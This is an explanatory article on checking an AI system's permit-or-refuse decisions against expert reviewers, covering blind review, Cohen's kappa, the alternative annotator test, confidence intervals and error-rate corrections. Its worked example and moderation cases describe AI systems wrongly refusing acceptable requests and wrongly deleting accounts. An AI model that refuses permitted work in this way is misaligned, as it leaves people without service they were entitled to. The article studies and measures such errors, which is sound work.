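# Checking an AI System's Policy Decisions with Expert Reviewers: Blind Review, Agreement Statistics and the Choice of Cases

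## What is being checked, and how an expert review works

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to apply written rules to individual cases, and some ask human experts to check the results. A policy decision is the label the system gives a case under a rule, such as "permit" or "refuse". In an expert review, people who know the rule well label some of the same cases. Comparing their labels with the system's gives an idea of how far to rely on the system.

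Removing a post is a familiar example of a policy decision. TikTok took down about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and the company put the precision of those decisions at 97.6%. Meta has also been shifting moderation from people to AI, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

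An AI company's use policy sets out what customers may not do with its model, and a system that enforces the policy has to permit or refuse each request as it arrives. For example, a person who asks for a convincing fake bank email may be a fraudster or someone who trains bank staff to spot fraud.

An AI can also judge whether a product complies with a law. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) gave language models excerpts of technical documentation for AI products and had them rate the probability that each product complied with a particular article of the EU AI Act.

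### Approving decisions and validating a system

People often call the human part of such arrangements a "human in the loop", but the phrase is loose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on content moderation, found that definitions vary considerably between academic disciplines. The phrase covers two quite different jobs.

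People can check an AI system's decisions through approval or validation. In approval, a person looks at a single decision before it takes effect, then lets it stand or changes it. In validation, experts rule on a set of cases to find out how far people can rely on the AI's decisions, including the great majority that no person will look at. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each decision "in the loop" and reviewing aggregate performance "over the loop". Over-the-loop review can handle large volumes, but it detects harm to individuals late.

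The same person may do both jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong output from a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who oversee the system as a whole. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects organisations to provide for both jobs. Its *Human review* guidance calls for a log of the AI decisions that reviewers override, with reasons, and a documented test plan with a sampling method, a sample size and a target accuracy.

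The Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, recommended something close to validation after a case about a single post. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional form of shell art, under the title "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". The work commemorated the children of a residential school in Canada where searchers had found unmarked graves. Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hate speech, one human reviewer removed it, and another upheld the removal on appeal. Meta restored the post once the Board selected the case. This corrected one decision, but the Board also recommended that Meta assess how accurately its reviewers apply the exceptions for artistic expression and for speech that condemns human rights violations.

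Corrected decisions, however many there are, do not validate a moderation system. To learn its error rate, someone has to sample decisions and judge them against the rules. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, by the European Commission's count. That 30% is not an error rate because, as Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, not everyone with a wrongly blocked post appeals, and the readiness to appeal differs between people and between groups. The Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission notes, but Davy calls what they have published so far "essentially meaningless".

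### The steps of a validation study

Validation starts with choosing the text of the rule that experts will apply and the labels they may give. The simplest scale is permit or refuse, but experts then have to put a doubtful case on one side or the other, and the data don't record their doubt. Marino and colleagues preferred a five-point scale, from a very low to a very high probability of compliance, partly because they did not regard compliance as a yes-or-no matter.

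Next the team needs cases. If it draws them at random from the system's real workload, it can extend the result to decisions that nobody reviewed. Marino and colleagues had no real workload to sample, since companies publish little or none of the documentation that the AI Act requires. They had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, for uses such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Their experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. Because the researchers chose the mix of compliant and non-compliant excerpts, the study cannot show how often an AI would err on a real regulator's caseload.

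The team should also write down at this stage what result would be good enough. The ICO wants the test plan to include the acceptable tolerance around the target accuracy. A team that sets its tolerance only after seeing the figures could justify almost any result.

Choosing experts tends to involve compromise. Few people who know the AI Act well have time for lengthy labelling work, so Marino and colleagues widened their search to people with general legal training. They recruited six people, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, who all listed regulation as a specialism. A legally trained member of the research team briefed them on the relevant articles, and three of the six then scored each excerpt and wrote their reasons.

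Those rulings are most useful when the experts reach them separately. In blind review, an expert rules on a case without seeing the AI's decision, reasons or confidence, or other reviewers' rulings. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labeled 320 responses and a second labeled 100 of them without seeing the labels from the first expert or the AI judge. The two experts agreed 77.5% of the time. If the second expert had seen the earlier labels, it would be impossible to tell how much of that agreement came from anchoring, the tendency to favor an answer one has already seen.

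The team needs one answer per case, the reference decision, to compare with the AI's, so it has to settle disagreements between reviewers. Marino and colleagues took the median of the three scores. A median is easy to compute and check, but it can hide a serious disagreement. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the experts gave 1, 5 and 5. The reference decision was therefore 5, a very high probability of compliance, although one of the three experts had concluded the opposite. The alternative is adjudication, in which the reviewers discuss the case or a further expert decides it. For *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, two annotators worked independently, then an expert reviewed 65 flagged decisions, including every one on which the annotators had disagreed, and made the final call.

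The AI's decision comes in only after this. Marino and colleagues ran ten language models from 2025 on the excerpts and compared their scores with the experts' medians. The comparison was slightly uneven because only the experts could look things up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the median on 54.2% of them and below it on 1.7%, a marked lean towards passing products. A regulator would want to know about that lean, which a measure of average distance from the experts would not show.

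The last step is to act on the result. For systems that do badly, the ICO suggests a fallback, such as returning to manual or partly manual processing while developers fix the fault. Sometimes the remedy is to stop using a language model to make the judgement. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI flight-booking agent kept to 20 rules. Fixed programmed checks covered 16 of them, and a language model helped judge the other four, such as whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation. After a study with human labels, the researchers re-scored all their methods with programmed checks alone.

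### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different reviewers rule on the same cases. Validity is whether their rulings apply the rule as its authors or final interpreters intend. A team can calculate reliability from its own data, but not validity, because reviewers who agree may all have made the same mistake.

Many of Meta's moderators once made the same mistake. In December 2021 a Facebook page posted a video of an altered Pied Piper cartoon in which the piper rids the Croatian city of Knin of its rats. The rats stood for ethnic Serbs, and the video alluded to a 1995 military operation that reportedly displaced and killed Serb civilians. Users reported the post 397 times, and about 40 Croatian-speaking moderators decided that it did not violate the hate speech policy. Their decisions were highly consistent, but the Oversight Board found that the post did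 violate the policy, and Meta had by then concluded that all the earlier reviews were wrong. The moderators had apparently read the policy as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats, when an implicit one was enough. Adding more moderators who read it the same way would not have revealed the mistake, and an AI that left the cartoon up would have scored perfectly against those 40 people despite making the wrong decision.

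Reliability is low when experts give conflicting answers. If the rule has one correct reading, some of them must be wrong, but the rule may also reasonably allow more than one ruling, which is called rating indeterminacy. The experts in Marino and colleagues' study reached 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions and attributed it to the subjectivity of legal judgement, under an Act that no court had yet interpreted. Much of the variation came from two experts, one stricter than the others and one more lenient, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers were right to keep them, because removing them would have made the panel more consistent without showing that the other four read the law correctly.

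### A worked example with 200 requests

Suppose an AI system permits or refuses 10,000 requests under a use policy. An expert reviews a random 200 of them blind, with these results:

| | Expert refuses | Expert permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refuses | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| AI permits | 4 | 166 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The expert's rulings are the reference decisions here, so a "true violation" is a request that the expert refused. Four figures can be calculated from the table.

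- Raw agreement is the share of all cases on which the AI and the expert gave the same ruling: (16 + 166) / 200, or 91%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the AI caught: 16 of 20, or 80%. Writers on content moderation often call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of permitted cases that the AI left alone: 166 of 180, or about 92%.
- Precision is the share of the AI's refusals that were right: 16 of 30, or about 53%.

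The system's 91% raw agreement with the expert hides a high rate of wrong refusals. By the expert's ruling, 14 of its 30 refusals, nearly half, were wrong. Agreement is still high because most requests are acceptable, and the 166 that both the system and the expert permitted make up most of the sample. Over all 10,000 requests, the sample suggests roughly 1,500 refusals, about 700 of them mistaken, and some 200 violations let through.

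Specificity and precision both reflect the same 14 mistaken refusals, but specificity depends on their share of acceptable requests and precision on their share of all refusals. A customer with an acceptable request has about an 8% chance of being refused, yet 47% of refusals are mistaken.

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people checked 30 runs of AI agents for policy violations and resolved their differences, and a committee of three language models judged the same runs. The committee matched the people on 24 of the 30 runs but caught only one of the five violations they had found. A committee that never reported a violation would have matched on 25. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, was only 0.14.

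The results from the 200 requests are quite uncertain. Sensitivity is calculated from only 20 violations, so catching or missing one more would change it by five percentage points. The results also depend on one expert's judgment. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) likewise had one person check 105 automated labels of how models had responded to requests, and that person agreed with 72 of them. The paper acknowledges that this measures agreement with one rater's application of the criteria and does not provide a consensus.

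### Three views and four disputed questions

Practitioners would disagree about how to read the table. Some judge the system by its agreement with independent experts. Others care more about how many errors of each kind it makes and what harm they do. Sceptics answer that human review often fails as a check, so a reviewer's approval may prove very little.

There are also four disputes about method, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research literature, lists some closely related questions as still open:

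- Should reviewers see the AI's decision before they rule?
- Which agreement statistic should a study report, and how high must it be?
- Should organisations train their reviewers to agree?
- Which cases should go to reviewers: those on which the AI is uncertain, those unlike anything it has met before, or a random draw?

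## The view that agreement with independent experts is the test

Many policy decisions have no official answer to check against. Nobody can look up whether an AI was right to refuse a request for a convincing fake bank email, and no court had interpreted the EU AI Act when Marino and colleagues asked legal experts to apply it. A team that wants to check such decisions can only compare them with what people who know the rule would decide. Those people disagree with each other, so even a very good system will not match all of them.

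On one view, an AI meets the standard if it agrees with independent experts as well as they agree with each other. Replacing one of the experts with the AI should then change the rulings no more than replacing that expert with a qualified colleague. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, defend a version of this test for researchers who use language models in place of human annotators, the people who label data. They think these researchers should have to show that the model is a better alternative than recruiting another annotator, taking its lower cost into account.

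Under this view, an AI has to meet the standard that people already accept for each other. In the worked example, the AI disagrees with the expert on 9% of requests. If a second expert would disagree with the first on 12%, a manager who calls the AI unreliable is asking for more agreement than the experts have with each other.

The experts have to rule separately for this test to work. If two people reach the same ruling without conferring, the most likely explanation is that both took it from the rule, or from a reading of the rule that their profession shares. If they conferred, one may have deferred to the other. So people who hold this view usually want blind review, and they want several experts because one expert's rulings don't show how much experts differ.

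### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is a poor way to compare an AI with experts because two raters can often agree by luck. If both permit nearly everything, they will match on most requests even without reading them. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a measure that accounts for this, now called Cohen's kappa.

Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In the worked example, the AI refused 30 of the 200 requests, a rate of 0.15, and the expert refused 20, a rate of 0.10. If their rulings were independent, they would both refuse a request with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 and both permit it with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, so the chance agreement is 0.015 + 0.765 = 0.78. With more than two labels, chance agreement is still found by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products.

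The AI and the expert actually agreed on 0.91 of the requests, which is 0.13 better than chance. The most they could have beaten chance by is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. Kappa is the first number as a share of the second:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.59

Chance alone would produce 156 matching rulings out of 200 requests, so agreement could exceed chance by at most 44 rulings. The AI and the expert matched on 182, which is 26 more than chance predicts, so kappa is 26/44, or about 0.59. Kappa is 1 if every ruling matches, 0 if the raters match only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they match less often.

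Someone who judges an AI against independent experts would ask a second expert to rule on the same 200 requests blind, rather than rely on the scales some statisticians have published that label kappas as "moderate" or "substantial". If the two experts reached a kappa of about 0.60 with each other, the AI's 0.59 with the first expert would be about as good as a colleague's, but if they reached 0.85, the AI would fall well short.

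### How well people agree on legal texts

Legal annotation gives some idea of how much agreement to expect between human reviewers. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) cites a survey by Braun of 29 publications that relied on labelled legal data. Agreement averaged 0.76 in studies that used Cohen's kappa, and about 0.68 in those that used Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which both allow more than two raters. No alpha in the survey was higher than 0.78. A team that required near-perfect agreement before trusting legal labels would have rejected almost all of this literature.

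The averages hide large differences between tasks. For the same study, eight third-year law students went through more than ten rounds of training and then labelled 200 provisions of EU regulations. Two or three of them worked on each task. The pair who marked references to other legal documents reached a kappa of 0.91 before any revision, as expected, since references like "Article 2" are easy to spot. The same pair reached only 0.62 when marking the terms a provision defined. The three who marked prohibitions had an alpha of 0.49 even though they agreed on 95% of the passages, because prohibitions were rare and chance agreement was therefore high.

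So a team can't take its baseline from another study. An AI with a kappa of 0.70 would be clearly worse than the students at finding references and would look better than them at finding prohibitions. The experts and the AI have to label the same cases under the same rule.

### Compliance with the EU AI Act

Researchers have compared several AI tools with legal experts on the AI Act, but not always in the way this view requires. *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli et al., 2026) describes a compliance checker, built at the University of Geneva, that combines a language model with a search of legal documents. The team tested it on cases such as algorithmic hiring, medical diagnostics and facial recognition in shops. It did well at identifying risk levels and the main legal duties, but less well on highly technical points and questions that involved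 other laws. Experts who reviewed it praised the depth of its legal reasoning and thought it useful before a formal audit.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell or use such a tool, but an expert who finds an analysis persuasive might not have reached the same conclusion alone. *Simplifying software compliance* reports a comparison closer to the standard. The researchers had AI tools look for gaps in the documentation of real open-source AI systems that count as high-risk, then compared the results with the opinions of legal experts. One tool, DoXpert, showed a moderate correlation with the experts, and the researchers found important problems with ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4.

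Marino and colleagues' 120 fictional excerpts described eight uses of AI. Each excerpt was about one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The experts' alpha of 0.651 is close to the average in Braun's survey, so the experts seem to have disagreed about as much as legal annotators usually do.

Of the two experts who caused much of the disagreement, one leaned towards non-compliance by 0.917 of a point and the other towards compliance by 0.600. The experts overall differed most on data governance and on the article about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Marino and colleagues asked the experts to flag excerpts they found difficult, but they flagged too few for the team to separate hard cases from easy ones this way.

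The researchers used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa to compare the ten models with the experts' median. On the study's five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. In the weighted version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the scores, so it is 1 for the first pair and 16 for the second. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance. The table also gives each model's lean, which is how far its scores were above or below the experts' median on average.

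| Model | Weighted kappa with the experts' median | Average lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 |

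All ten models are now old, and the best were already close to the experts. Squared penalties overstate their agreement a little, because a model that is often one point off is penalized very little. But a regulator who passed every product with a 4 or a 5 would care a good deal about the difference between a 3 and a 4.

GPT-4o ranked the excerpts in nearly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.842, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.856. But it scored them almost half a point too high on average, so a regulator with a fixed pass mark would have let too many products through. When the researchers told it to be "harsh" and "critical", this bias shrank, but its results on the other three measures got worse.

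o3 mini's lean towards compliance, 0.742 of a point, is not much larger than the lenient expert's. Someone who judges AI by the human standard could fairly say that a regulator who would employ that expert has no reason to reject the model on this ground. I think the comparison is less fair than it looks, though, because the lenient expert would handle only some of the files and stricter colleagues would handle the rest. A regulator that used o3 mini for everything would apply the same lean to every company.

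### Why a model can agree with the median better than experts agree with each other

Nine of the ten models have a weighted kappa above the experts' alpha of 0.651. The two figures measure different things, so this doesn't show that the nine models agree with legal experts better than legal experts agree with each other.

The main difference is that the models had an easier target. A median of three scores is steadier than any one of them, since it leaves out the strictest and the most lenient score on each excerpt. To get a rough idea of the size of the effect, suppose that every request has a right answer and that each expert finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of requests.

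The majority ruling of three such experts is right when all three are right (51.2%) or exactly two are (38.4%), so it is right 89.6% of the time. An AI that is right 80% of the time agrees with the majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 74% of requests. That is higher than the 68% rate at which two experts agree with each other, although the AI is no more accurate than they are. An AI that was always right would agree with the majority on only about 90% of requests, because the majority is sometimes wrong.

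The statistics also differ. Alpha summarises the spread among all the individual scores, while the weighted kappa compares one model's scores with one set of medians, and the two estimate chance agreement differently. Marino and colleagues could have calculated a weighted kappa between each expert and the median, but this would have favoured the experts. The median of three scores is always one of the three, so on each excerpt, at least one expert matches it exactly.

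### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to compare an AI fairly with a human expert. It measures how closely each matches the rulings of the other experts. The test requires at least three experts, and the researchers found that 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases were usually enough.

1. Leave one expert out. For each case, work out what share of the remaining experts gave the same ruling as the AI, and what share gave the same ruling as the expert who was left out. For scores on a scale, use the distance from the remaining experts' scores instead.
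2. Give the AI a point if it matches the others at least as well as the expert does. Give the expert a point if the expert matches them at least as well as the AI does. In a tie, both get a point. Then divide each total by the number of cases.
3. Test whether the AI's result is significantly higher than the expert's result minus an allowance, epsilon. This is a paired t-test, which takes account of how much the difference varies from case to case.
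4. Do the same for every other expert, then correct for the number of tests, since the more tests a team runs, the likelier it is that some succeed by luck. The researchers recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, set so that on average no more than 5% of the AI's wins are false.
5. Work out the winning rate, the share of experts against whom the AI won. The AI passes if it is at least one half.

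Suppose experts A and B refuse a request, expert C permits it, and the AI refuses it. When A is left out, the AI and A each match one of the two remaining experts, so they tie. The same happens when B is left out. When C is left out, the AI matches both remaining experts and C matches neither, so only the AI gets a point.

The researchers justify epsilon on the grounds that experts are expensive and hard to find, so a team might reasonably accept an AI that matches the other experts slightly less well than a human expert would. They suggest 0.2 when the reviewers are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for casual online workers. When they varied epsilon for four models, nearly all passed on almost every dataset with epsilon above 0.3, and they failed on every dataset but one with epsilon below 0.05. An AI that passes at 0.2 may therefore be measurably worse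 than the experts it would replace, and anyone who reports a pass should also report the epsilon used.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. The other two were among the only three datasets with expert annotators, so experts were harder to replace than students or online workers, even with the larger allowance. Results also varied within a dataset. When describing images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical.

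### What a pass can hide

An AI can pass the test without catching a single violation when one label is much more common than the other, as it is in most moderation. Suppose that three experts rule on 100 requests, refuse the same 10 and permit the other 90. An AI that permits everything ties with each expert on 90 requests and loses on 10, so its result is 0.90 against the expert's 1.00. With an epsilon of 0.2, that result only has to be significantly above 0.80, and it is (t = −3.3). The AI therefore beats all three experts and passes with a winning rate of 1. It would fail with an epsilon of 0.1.

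Something similar happened in one dataset the researchers used, where people rated summaries for consistency and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, one of the weakest models in the study, also gave the top score very often. It passed the test on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. For data like this, Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. A team that checks refusals should use this version, because the standard test may approve a system that always gives the most common label.

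Mistakes that the experts share are a harder problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI gets a perfect result by always giving the experts' majority answer when the rulings are labels, or their mean when the rulings are scores. An AI that is right when most of the experts are wrong loses points. For example, an AI that removed the Pied Piper cartoon would have scored worse than the moderators who wrongly left it up.

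The majority can also outvote a minority that has noticed something real. Calderon and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where the one annotator who recognises a post as offensive often belongs to an underrepresented group. They suggest changing the test for tasks like this, where a rule may reasonably allow more than one ruling.

A team could also make the test easier by choosing weak reviewers. The researchers admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask anyone who uses it to report who the reviewers were and how well they agreed. If a team has only one real expert, as in the example with 200 requests, they suggest also recruiting less expert people and checking whether they or the AI come closer to the expert's rulings. This would show whether the AI is better than the less expert reviewers, but the expert's mistakes would still count as correct.

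### Judging research proposals

On some questions, models are still far from matching experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. This task depends more on judgement than on applying a rule, but it is a good test of the view because there is no answer key. Experienced researchers agreed with the reference label in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed in 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

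Even this level of agreement took some work to reach. Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. After the discussions, the figure was 68%, counting only preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about.

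The 53% agreement rate is a problem for anyone who takes expert agreement as the whole standard, because an AI that tossed a coin would have agreed with the researchers almost as often as they agreed with each other. Some of their disagreements came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or from different views of what makes research important. But Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to a researcher misreading a proposal. If experts disagree because they are careless, the AI has a lower standard to meet, and the people who set that standard may not notice.

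Baig and colleagues avoided this by keeping only clear cases. They took pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs. They then compared the models and the other researchers against the same labels on essentially the same pairs, so the 60% and the 77% are comparable, unlike the two figures from the AI Act study.

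The 77% is an estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals and the team had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models' scores are uncertain too, by about ten percentage points either way, and most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

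Part of the gap may come from how the models approached the task. Both people and models were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but the models did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong objected that nobody had tried very hard, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might change both figures, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when set to reason for longer.

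It may also be the experts who are wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by results instead of opinions. Models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, a separate AI agent ran them, and the score depended on what the experiments achieved. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the baseline, which was the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, and was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

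The two results don't contradict each other, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and the TASTE study didn't include Opus 5.5. But Sherburn could tell that a model had overtaken the experts only because the experiments produced results that could be scored. If a model became better than experts at choosing proposals, it would start to disagree with them where they were wrong, and its TASTE score would fall.

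## The view that the error rate is what matters

A second view is that the purpose of expert review is to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and in which direction. People affected by policy decisions usually want to know this. Someone whose acceptable request was just refused gains little from hearing that the AI agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa provides them. Suppose a rival system rules on the same 200 requests as the AI in the worked example, and the same expert's rulings serve as the reference decisions:

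| | Original system | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 14 | 4 |
| Missed violations | 4 | 9 |
| Precision | 53% | 73% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 55% |
| Raw agreement | 91% | 93.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The two systems have the same kappa because kappa counts a mismatch the same way whichever rater refused. But customers with ordinary requests would much prefer the rival, and people who might receive a fake bank email would prefer the original.

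Davy connects each kind of error with a right that the Digital Services Act is meant to protect. Recall, or sensitivity, relates to consumers' right to a safe experience online, and precision shows how far a platform restricts its users' freedom of expression. The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now call for separate accuracy, precision and recall figures for each type of automated moderation system. Recall is the hardest to supply. A platform can estimate precision by checking a sample of what it removed, but to estimate recall it also has to look for violations in what it left up.

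### What each error costs

To judge from both error counts which system is better, someone has to decide how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal counts as 1 and a missed violation as *c*, the original system's errors total 14 + 4*c* and the rival's total 4 + 9*c*. The totals are equal when *c* is 2. The rival has the lower total if the two errors are equally bad (13 against 18), and the original does if a missed violation is ten times as bad (54 against 94).

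The same sum can show whether a system is worth having at all. With no AI, all 20 violations would get through, and the sum would be 20*c*. The original system improves on that only if *c* is above 0.875, so a company that used it to enforce a trivial rule might do more harm than good.

The harm an error does depends on the rule and on what follows from the decision. A user can repost a deleted comment, but someone whose account is deleted may lose years of photographs and contacts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI. An error that nobody can easily reverse should count for more.

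Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the EU AI Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They argue that accuracy is not purely technical, because whoever measures it has to choose which errors to prioritise and who should bear the risk. A team that reports only kappa or raw agreement also makes this choice, perhaps without noticing.

### What 200 reviewed cases can settle

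Error rates from a sample are estimates, and with 200 cases they are rough ones. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. If a team drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small samples and rare errors, the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works better than the familiar "plus or minus" formula. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, its two ends are

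(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

In the worked example, the team knows the AI's decisions on all 10,000 requests, so it can apply the results from the expert's sample to the 1,500 refusals and 8,500 permissions.

| | In the sample | 95% Wilson interval | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were right (precision) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 36% to 70% | 540 to 1,050 of 1,500 |
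| Permissions that were missed violations | 4 of 170 (2.4%) | 0.9% to 5.9% | 80 to 500 of 8,500 |
| Violations caught (sensitivity) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58% to 92% | |

The review establishes that the system makes many wrong refusals, at least 450 or so. Its estimate of missed violations is much less precise, since the highest plausible number is more than six times the lowest. This uncertainty matters most when misses are very harmful. If each miss is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, misses account for most of the harm from the system's errors, and the team knows least about how many there are.

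To estimate a proportion *p* to within about plus or minus *E*, a team needs roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E² cases. Estimating precision to within five percentage points therefore takes about 380 refusals. Only 15% of requests end in refusal, so a team would have to draw some 2,550 requests at random to get that many. Drawing at random from the refusals alone requires far fewer reviews. Estimating the rate of missed violations to within about one percentage point takes some 880 permissions. If the expert again found misses in 2.4% of them, the interval would run from about 1.5% to 3.6%, or 130 to 300 missed violations. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases.

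Even if a review finds no errors, the AI may still be making some. If the expert had checked the 170 permissions and found no violations, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.8%, or about 150 requests. By a common rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed, so a company that wants to show that its AI misses fewer than one violation per 1,000 permissions has to review about 3,000 permissions and find no violations. That rate may still be too high for a rule against something rare and very dangerous.

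All these figures assume that the team drew its cases at random; requests chosen because the AI was unsure about them would give different error rates.

### Correcting the AI's own count

An AI's refusal rate is a poor estimate of the violation rate. In the worked example, the AI refused 15% of requests, but the expert found violations in only 10%. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, because the share of people who test positive can differ from the share who have the disease. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it.

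Refusals come from two sources. The AI refuses a share of the true violations equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the acceptable requests equal to 1 minus its specificity:

AI's rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (AI's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that in a later month the AI refuses 18% of 10,000 requests, and experts review none of them. In the earlier review, sensitivity was 0.80 and specificity was 0.922, so the true rate is (0.18 + 0.922 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.922 − 1) = 0.102 / 0.722, or about 14%.

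Refusals rose by only a fifth, from 15% to 18%, but violations rose by about two fifths, from 10% to 14%. The AI's wrong refusals come from acceptable requests, which became slightly less common, so violations must account for slightly more than the whole increase. About 1,130 of the 1,800 refusals would be right, which raises precision from 53% to 63% although the AI is no better than before. So a team should not apply one month's precision figure to another month with a different share of violations.

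The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed since the expert measured them. If specificity had fallen from 92% to 89%, the AI would also have refused 18% of requests with no rise in violations. The team could not tell from the AI's own count which had happened. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention such a change, caused by a bug that more than doubled the company's wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Anyone who applied the earlier error rates to that period would have mistaken the bug for a wave of violations.

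#### Recent use with AI judges

Researchers who have one language model grade another's answers now use the same formula, with "correct answer" in place of "violation". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw score overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. In their simulations, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 that people had also labelled, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

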